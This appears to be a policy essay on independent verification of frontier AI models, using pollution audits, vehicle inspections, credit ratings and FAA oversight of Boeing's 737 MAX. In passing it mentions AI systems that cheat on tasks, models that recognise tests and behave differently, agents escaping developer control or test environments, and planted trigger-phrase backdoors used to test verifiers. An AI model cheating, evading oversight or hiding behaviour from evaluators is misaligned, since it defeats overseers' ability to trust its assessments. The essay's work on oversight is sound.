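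Groups of AI agents are even harder to assess because each agent can react to the others. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt acknowledged that the researchers lacked good ways to understand what AI was doing and aiming at when many agents worked together. They also had only six days on site, over three visits. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice for ordinary releases. He expects the problem to get worse.

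Tests can still rule some things out. Mallen thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they aren't doing so to pursue a very long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he finds it hard to say at any given time whether they are enough.

An honest evaluator will therefore sometimes have to say it doesn't know. Apollo did something similar in February 2026, when it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after examining it, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. A financial auditor who can't gather enough evidence can refuse to give an opinion on a company's accounts, and investors treat the refusal as a serious warning. AI developers face no comparable pressure. The White House accord doesn't specify what a board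 must do even when an auditor finds a serious problem, and a developer in a hurry could easily present an inconclusive assessment as one that found nothing wrong. If the evaluator can't reach a conclusion because the developer withheld access or time, the developer should have to supply what was missing before it releases the model.

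## Does choosing and paying the inspector change what is reported?

A verifier that reports a serious problem risks losing the client. If it hides the problem, it risks losing its licence when somebody finds out. A simple model compares the two risks. A verifier that cares only about money will report truthfully when:

p × L > d × V

Here *p* is the chance that somebody catches a false report, and *L* is what the verifier loses if that happens. *V* is the value of the client's future business, and *d* is how much an unfavorable report adds to the chance of losing it.

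If the client is worth $5 million to the verifier, and a bad report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, reporting the problem costs the verifier $2 million on average. If the verifier would lose a licence worth $20 million for hiding the problem, it will report it only if the chance of being caught is at least 10%.

Many verifiers would be honest at much lower odds, because they have consciences and take pride in their work. But the penalty is often much smaller than the loss of a licence. Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. A verifier with $2 million at stake would come out ahead by lying even if it were certain to pay that fine. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, lost its clients after the scandal. But Scholl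 adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left.

| Arrangement | Gain from hiding the problem | Chance of detection needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays; licence worth $20 million | $2 million | 10% |
| Common pool pays, but client still chooses | $2 million | 10% |
| Regulator assigns verifier at random | Nothing | None |
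| Random assignment, but client offers a $1 million bribe | $1 million | 5% |
| Client chooses and pays; worst penalty is a $745,000 fine | $2 million | Even certainty is not enough |

Random assignment reduces *d* to zero, because the client can neither pick the verifier nor drop it. Paying from a common pool reduces *d* much less if the client still chooses, since the verifier still wants the next job. But a fixed fee stops verifiers from skipping work to undercut each other on price. A generous fee also raises *L*, because it makes the verifier's licence worth more.

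Back-checks raise *p*, the chance of detection. If someone repeats 20% of inspections and recognises three-quarters of the false reports among them, *p* is 15%. That would be enough to keep the verifier honest in every row of the table except the last, and the client would have to offer a bribe of more than $3 million.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested all these reforms together in Gujarat, one of India's main industrial states. Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules already required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.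 An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

In practice, a plant could buy a report without getting a full audit. Plants outside the reform said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its review of them was mostly a formality.

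The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers randomly put 233 plants into the reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed system and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

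Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers. Back-checks found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases.

The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the reformed plants, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. Some cheating continued. Auditors at reformed plants still put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

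The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave a plant little reason to clean up unless it was polluting far above the limit.

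Every reformed plant got random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they thought somebody might check those reports too. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool.

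Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to work much better together. Auditors could collect the higher fee without doing more work if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring them clients without random assignment. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

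About 30% of plants under both systems submitted no audit at all in a typical year. Improving auditors' incentives does not stop firms from avoiding audits, and voluntary verification of AI has the same problem.

### When the state fixes the price but the customer chooses

New York's vehicle emissions tests help fill one of the gaps left by the Gujarat experiment. The state sets the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose which garage or other licensed station to visit. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 stations.

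Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised an inspection station's pass rate by nearly 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising until a station had about five or six competitors.

Several comparisons suggest that stations facing more competition passed more cars because they cheated, rather than because they had better mechanics or tested cleaner cars. Competition did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. It raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones, which had to meet a stricter rule that made the test harder to manipulate. It also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

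With no competitors nearby, new stations were stricter than established ones, but they became lenient much faster as the number of competitors rose. Bennett and colleagues think new stations used leniency to win customers because they couldn't charge less for the test.

Most of the money at stake was in repairs rather than tests. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a garage could make more than $1,000 a year in gross profit from servicing a single car. A fixed fee therefore barely changed *V*. Accenture's separate business deal with Anthropic creates the same problem.

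In 2010, New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the state's stations, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations still became more lenient when they had more competitors. Fixed fees and occasional audits therefore don't seem to be enough to prevent leniency if the client can go elsewhere, although much more frequent undercover audits might have worked.

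### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default on their debts. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that more competition among these agencies made their ratings worse, though many policymakers had expected it to improve them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated the business for decades. Then Fitch, a much smaller agency, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

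As Fitch gained ground in an industry, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings to the companies in it, and the ratings became less useful for predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the worse ratings there probably weren't caused by defaults being harder to predict. Fitch's growth also didn't follow growth in borrowing or profits. Becker and Milbourn used only Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict where it would grow later, which reduced the chance that some later event explained both its growth and the worse ratings. This evidence is less convincing than a randomised experiment, but it makes the most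 obvious alternative explanations unlikely.

Competition raises *d*, because an unhappy client can go elsewhere, and lowers *L*, because an agency that expects smaller future profits has less reason to protect its reputation. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's scheme, which depends on competition between verifiers. To offset this, officials would need a much better chance of catching bad work than investors had of catching bad credit ratings, which could take years to prove wrong.

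### When the borrower began to pay

Investors used to pay for credit ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years between the two changes to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate was enough to save an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

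S&P's new ratings may still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to private information. It found that issuer-paid agencies became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. The companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also later earned higher profits. Payment by the client may therefore have changed the ratings without making them worse, at least while two established agencies had valuable reputations to protect.

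The studies agree that ratings changed when the payer changed, but it is hard to choose between these explanations. Ratings rose only where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, which suggests a conflict of interest. However, a company with weak credit may also have the most useful private information to share.

Changing who pays can also create a new conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that agencies paid by investors can bias their ratings towards those investors' positions, although less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. For example, a bank that already owns a bond may not want it to be rated poorly. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business but argues that ending issuer payment would not be enough to make ratings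 accurate. Agencies may still have little reason to work hard on their ratings once they no longer need to please issuers.

AI testing could have the same problem if customers or governments paid for it. A government department that has just moved its work onto a developer's model would not welcome a report that the model is unsafe.

### Random assignment for AI verifiers

Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave like the agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis. If one agency hesitated to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could take it to another. Scholl thinks that independent verification organisations would likewise enforce the minimum the government allowed and compete on speed and cost, and that a strict one would lose business.

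He adds that some customers might even prefer a developer with a lenient verifier. Somebody who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code, because they would suffer in a fire. But a company that buys an AI model may care more about its features than its safety, since strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

The US laws and bills on AI verification described above all leave the choice of verifier to the developer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this feature of the FRONTIER Act and of Connecticut's pilot, and proposes compulsory insurance instead, to give insurers a stake in judging the risk. Assigning verifiers at random is a more direct solution, but Scholl thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. A verifier that got the same number of clients whatever it did would have little reason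 to spend money on a better test.

The regulator could make verifiers compete on accuracy instead of for clients. For example, officials could secretly plant weaknesses in a test model and give a verifier that finds 99% of them twice as many assignments as one that finds 91%, while still choosing at random which developers each verifier inspects. Gujarat's accuracy bonus worked similarly. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical contract in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

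This requires officials who can tell good testing from bad, but so does Hadfield and Clark's market. Officials who can measure quality can reward it directly, and if they can't measure it, competition for clients won't produce it either. This shared requirement makes Scholl's dilemma less serious than it seems and weakens the case for letting developers choose the inspector.

Innovation in AI testing also doesn't depend entirely on paying clients. METR relies on donations, and it developed a widely used measure of AI progress without needing to sell it to a developer. The measure is based on how long a task an AI agent can complete, and that length had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*

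The practical problems are harder. An evaluator may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, so drawing a new one each year would waste a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to get to know a client. AI evaluators also specialise, so a group that studies biological weapons can't easily replace one that looks for deception. The regulator could draw from a separate list for each subject, but some lists might have only one or two names.

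Developers would also worry about letting an outside evaluator see their most valuable secrets. They could have a right to object to a particular evaluator for stated reasons, as they do under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, and the regulator would make the final decision. This would give a developer some influence, but much less than the power to hire and fire the evaluator.

Back-checks may be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same place ten days later and compare the numbers. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test if the developer keeps an exact copy of the model, but many safety reports depend on judgement. If one evaluator says that deception is unlikely and a second disagrees, that doesn't show that the first was dishonest. If a back-check could recognise only one false report in ten, the regulator would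 have to repeat every evaluation to reach the 10% chance of detection in the first example.

A back-check also needs to examine something the developer could not prepare for. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day, but the back-checkers arrived unannounced. Because AI models can often recognise tests, repeating a test may produce the same misleading result. Records of how a model behaved in ordinary use would be a better check.

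Support for changing how developers pay evaluators is growing. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore alternatives urgently. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But the evidence from New York's garages suggests that a pool would achieve little if developers could still choose which evaluators it paid.

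### Evaluators that refuse the developers' money

The donors who let METR work without fees include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, and large foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR says it also receives government money, through funding from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from losing control of AI.

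METR has tightened its rules on donations. In a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including any they direct someone else to make. This closes a loophole, since an employee's wealth may depend heavily on the company METR is assessing.

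Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as their counterparts are in more established industries. Apollo relies on a conflict-of-interest policy. Fees could support many more evaluators than donations can, which matters if every frontier developer will need one.

*V* still applies to an evaluator that refuses fees, because access is valuable too. METR uses its free access to the companies' models for general research as well as for evaluations. Suppose an evaluator takes no money from developers and raises $10 million a year from donors, $3 million of which depends on its being able to study unreleased models. If publishing a critical report raises its chance of losing access by 40 percentage points, the report reduces its expected funding by $1.2 million a year.

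METR's terms with AI developers have improved a great deal since its first projects. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, with too little access for a proper evaluation and no right to share its findings with outsiders. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape their developers' control. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR reported that they had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also states that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

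Working with four companies at once probably helped, because a company that withdrew would have stood out. Having several companies also makes *d* × *V* smaller, since an evaluator that loses access to one developer can still study the other three. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR can't make any of them do so again. A legal right of access would remove METR's dependence on their consent more reliably than a rule against fees.

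Donors can also influence evaluators. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Funders*). An organisation that depends on one donor has a reason to please it, whatever the donor's motives. A foundation worried about AI, for instance, might prefer alarming findings, which would push an evaluator in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. Having several large donors with different views would help, but few nonprofits can arrange that.

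Evaluators also compete with developers for staff. Barnes wrote that soaring pay at AI companies was making it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator's employee who hopes to earn much more at OpenAI in two years has a personal reason not to annoy the company, even if their current employer takes no money from OpenAI. A cooling-off period reduces this incentive, but it may also discourage people from becoming evaluators.

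Owning shares is a more direct conflict of interest. Somebody who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may still own stock worth more than several years of their new salary. If they hold $500,000 of it and a critical report would lower its value by 10%, they would lose $50,000 by writing the report. A rule against financial ties between the two organisations would not cover this, because the shares belong to the employee. Evaluators could require staff to sell their shares in AI developers, or keep shareholders off any assessment that might affect the price. Avoiding every investment that depends on AI is harder, because ordinary index funds now hold so much of it, but a small indirect holding is much less worrying than a large stake in the company under review.

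## Can a regulator supervise work it no longer does?

Back-checks and accuracy bonuses work only if the regulator's staff can recognise a bad report. People in aviation disagree about whether a regulator keeps such staff after delegating most of the work. In 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, and argued that this would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in quality. Inspectors can't be on the factory floor while they are signing off finished aircraft, so delegating routine work should let the regulator concentrate on the largest risks.

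Three unions representing FAA engineers and other staff had argued the opposite in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. They objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the unions warned that later audits were unlikely to find an unsafe design. By the time of an audit, many of the aircraft would be carrying passengers. Unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the warning became hard to dismiss after two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

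### How Boeing came to choose the FAA's representatives

For decades the FAA relied on designated engineering representatives. Many of them worked for the manufacturer, but the FAA appointed each one individually. In *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, FAA engineer Mike Dostert explains that Boeing would propose a candidate, and FAA engineers would judge the person's technical ability, knowledge of the rules and ethics. A representative's authority depended on the FAA engineers' opinion of them. Representatives could also contact those engineers directly, so the FAA heard about problems early.

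In 2005 the FAA created a new programme, which took full effect in 2009. Under it, the FAA authorised the company, which appointed and managed the engineers with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members when the FAA was certifying the MAX. Boeing managers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency's specialists. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer believed the new programme had removed that check.

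After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how hard it had become for unit members to talk to the FAA. Members had to try to resolve difficulties within the unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand a method the FAA had already documented, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

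The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It had about two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work. They had to make the approvals the FAA had kept for itself and supervise the 1,500 people at Boeing who handled the rest.

The programme was meant to let the FAA delegate familiar, low-risk designs and stay closely involved in anything new or critical. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It also did not reliably spend the time this saved on the largest risks. The House committee cites a 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, which found that the FAA's oversight often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

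### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The software at the centre of both crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing designed it for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. MCAS did not check the sensor's reading against a second sensor, so it could act on a faulty one.

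Some FAA staff may have been briefed on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find out what they had heard. FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS relied on or how far it could move the tail. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, and the existing description was scattered across revisions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong, and it arrived too late to influence the design. Important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

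The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but then delegated that review to Boeing. According to Dostert, a manager in the oversight office told investigators that this was because of limited staff and a tight schedule. The international reviewers believed that if the FAA had been involved, it would probably have made Boeing change the design to make it safer. Nobody can prove this, but a specialist who knew that one bad sensor could repeatedly force the nose down would have had an obvious reason to ask why the system relied on a single sensor.

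Members of Boeing's unit knew much more. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions on which they did not pass on important information:

- In 2013 a member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had worried that if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".
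- In 2016 a member asked whether MCAS might keep activating after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing reviewed the question and decided that no requirement had been broken. The FAA never heard about it.
- Several members knew that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. They didn't tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

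Boeing disputed the committee's account of the 2013 decision. It told the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record limited the name to internal use.

This is the strongest evidence that a regulator can lose the knowledge it needs for supervision. The FAA had the legal right to question Boeing about the simulator test, but it would have needed to know there was something to ask about. A rule that requires designees to report only specific items has the same weakness, because someone has to foresee which items will matter.

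Expertise would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the specialists they did have. Dostert reports that about a dozen FAA engineers and managers shared concerns about the MAX's rudder cables. The House committee found that senior managers sided with Boeing on that issue and on lightning protection for the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

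### Pressure on the engineers

Boeing had its own evidence of pressure before the FAA certified the MAX. In an internal survey of unit members in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the House committee that they knew about the survey but didn't regard pressure as a significant problem. The international reviewers also found signs of pressure and thought conflicting priorities might be the cause.

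Boeing had much to lose if the schedule slipped or pilots needed more training. According to Dostert, its contract with Southwest Airlines set a $280 million penalty if the MAX required extra training. A unit member who insisted on describing MCAS as a new function could have cost Boeing that much.

In 2020 Congress ordered another review, by a panel of experts from government, unions, airlines and industry. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, from February 2024, found that Boeing had restructured the unit, making retaliation harder but still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough first. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported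 to the old ones. A unit member's company supervisor, who could influence their pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, and Boeing had none. Experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversaw it. Panel members also heard that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the FAA's oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting the team.

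The panel also found that FAA staff had been asking unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers and quality control. It told the FAA to stop, because reporting on those matters was the job of Boeing or the FAA itself. A regulator that doesn't know enough about what is happening in a company will turn to the people who do, but if those people work for the company, every extra question puts them at risk with their managers.

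### The defence from the safety record

Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work to industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently engaged. Defenders of delegation can point to the record of US airlines, which had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while flying more than ten million flights a year. They can also point to the gap in engineering staff. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing.

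The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under some form of delegation. It is much weaker evidence for the system introduced after 2005, because many of the aircraft in service in those years were older designs. The FAA certified the 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 under the earlier system, in which it chose its own representatives. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the new system, and regulators grounded both. Two aircraft are a small sample, and the House committee accepts that delegation did not cause all of their problems.

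Dostert also uses the older aircraft to dispute the FAA's claim that it would need 10,000 more employees to stop relying on manufacturers. The FAA certified those models with fewer people in its Seattle office than it has now. Today's aircraft contain more complicated software, so the same number of people might not be enough. But the FAA could also have kept control over who represented it, as it had before, which takes far fewer people than doing everything itself.

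### The reforms of 2020 and what has come of them

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which created the expert panel, gave back some of that control. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists what the agency has done since. In October 2021 the agency ordered its employees to review and accept or reject every new unit member at companies authorised to approve their own designs. A September 2022 policy requires these companies to investigate any alleged interference and report the results. It also lets unit members speak freely to FAA officials at any time. Independent specialists now examine new designs early in the process.

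In 2023 the FAA also proposed policies on what information manufacturers must disclose, including any change that would materially alter what they had already submitted. This reform comes closest to addressing the MCAS problem, since the FAA's understanding of the software was out of date. A 2024 law added ethics training for unit members, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

Congress gave the FAA 30 days to convene the expert panel, but it first met in March 2023, more than two years later. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) page records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025 and returned the last of the airworthiness certificates in July 2026.

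The FAA had better evidence for that decision than for its 2023 plan to restore Boeing's authority, which stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the 2023 plan had no objective criteria and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. In 2025 and 2026, the FAA could compare eight months of findings from the alternating weeks.

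This was still a weaker test than a back-check. The FAA and Boeing signed for different aircraft, so the comparison could reveal a difference in their averages but not a false report on a particular aircraft. Boeing also knew which weeks the FAA was signing. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design. A MAX built exactly to the original design would still have had the original MCAS, so good results on certificates are little evidence that Boeing's engineers can be trusted to approve designs. Now that Boeing signs all the certificates, the FAA will have to rely on inspections and audits to notice if standards fall.

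### Outside designees and offshore verifiers

Some people who have worked as designees think reforms inside the manufacturers will never be enough. Richard Kucera was a designee for more than 33 years and deputy administrator of GE Aviation's ODA unit. In Aviation Week's *FAA ODA ‘Designees’ Need Training*, he writes that he came under pressure to fix the company's failings when his job was to identify them. He refused, and then quit. For companies that won't reform, he supports Mike Borfitz's proposal to keep the FAA's procedures but give a third party control of the unit. Independent organisations already do this for companies that modify existing aircraft.

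Kucera thinks such organisations behave better, but he has worked for them, so he isn't a neutral judge. The proposal would stop a manufacturer from setting its designees' salaries or deciding whom to furlough. But a manufacturer that chose and paid the third party would regain much of that influence, just as drivers have influence over New York's garages, so the FAA would have to assign the third party. Outsiders would also know less about a new aircraft than the engineers who work on it, and lack of knowledge was not the problem with Boeing's unit members.

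Dostert would rather go back to individual representatives whom the FAA selects and talks to directly. The representatives would still have inside knowledge, though the company would still pay them. This seems the better option for design work, where a reviewer needs to understand years of decisions, while a third party might do well at inspecting finished products.

US offshore drilling shows how easily a government can give up control over who verifies safety. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a 2016 rule required companies to use verifiers approved by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement for certain checks on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration dropped the approval requirement, though companies still had to use an independent third party. MPR News reported that Scott Angelle, the bureau's director and a former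 board member of an oil pipeline company, had promised in 2018 that the changes would not harm safety.

The change spared the bureau the work of judging verifiers, but that was the part of its job that would have kept it informed. It is very hard to tell from accidents whether the change made drilling more dangerous, because blowouts as bad as Deepwater Horizon are so rare.

### Why a clean record proves so little

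Suppose a regulator licenses two verifiers. The clients of the good one have a combined 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of the bad one have a 1% chance. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of *n* years without a disaster is:

(1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

The probability of a perfect record over ten years is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, for the good verifier and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, for the bad one. Both will very probably have a perfect record, even though the bad verifier's clients are ten times as dangerous.

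If the regulator starts out thinking that a verifier is equally likely to be good or bad, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the verifier is good from 50% to only 52%. To become 95% confident, it would need about 325 clean years. Without any assumption about the two types of verifier, ten clean years rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 26%.

The table compares this with other evidence the regulator might collect. The back-check figures are based on the assumptions that 2% of the good verifier's reports and 20% of the bad verifier's reports are false, and that the checker recognises every false report.

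| Evidence | Chance with the good verifier | Chance with the bad verifier | Confidence that the verifier is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years without a disaster | 99.0% | 90.4% | 52% |
| 100 years without a disaster | 90.5% | 36.6% | 71% |
| At least one disaster in ten years | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9% |
| No more than two false reports in 30 back-checks | 97.8% | 4.4% | 96% |

A regulator can learn from a disaster, but too late to prevent it. It learns far more from thirty back-checks than from a century without a disaster. If the checker recognises only half of the false reports, the regulator needs roughly twice as many checks.

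Aviation regulators have an advantage because airlines make millions of flights a year, so even a fairly rare defect soon shows up, but the Boeing 737 MAX still flew for 17 months before its first crash. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they replace their models so often that a clean safety record may come mostly from models no longer in use.

### Near misses and planted faults

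Near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are about 100 near misses for every disaster, then over ten years the good verifier's clients will have about one near miss and the bad verifier's clients about ten. For AI, a near miss might be a model that gets out of a test environment but does no damage, or a safeguard that fails during an attempt at misuse that is caught only by luck.

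A regulator can supervise work it no longer does only if it hears about near misses, and a company with few reports may be safe or secretive. Boeing's simulator test was a near miss of a kind, and the FAA never heard about it. The 2024 panel found that Boeing employees doubted that the company's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved what the managers heard. Dostert wants a third party to run an anonymous reporting system for FAA engineers and company designees, similar to the one NASA runs for pilots. An AI regulator could set up the same kind of system for developers and verifiers, and should treat a sudden fall in reports as a reason to visit.

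Officials can plant faults to test whether a verifier can find a problem at all. They might secretly train a model to give dangerous help only when a request contains an unusual phrase, then see which verifiers notice. If one verifier finds 19 of 20 planted faults and a rival finds 12, the regulator has learned something useful within weeks. But officials can plant only the faults they have thought of, and a verifier may learn to look for those. The method would be least useful against mistakes like the one in MCAS, where much of the danger came from an assumption about how fast pilots would react.

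### What an AI regulator would need

An AI regulator with five licensed verifiers would need 150 back-checks to test each one 30 times. If each check took two specialists three weeks, that would be 900 person-weeks of work, enough to keep 20 people busy for a year. The regulator would need more staff to plant faults, investigate near misses and judge whether the verifiers' methods were out of date. A technical staff of 30 or 40 might be enough. A government could afford that, but it is more engineers than the FAA had overseeing Boeing.

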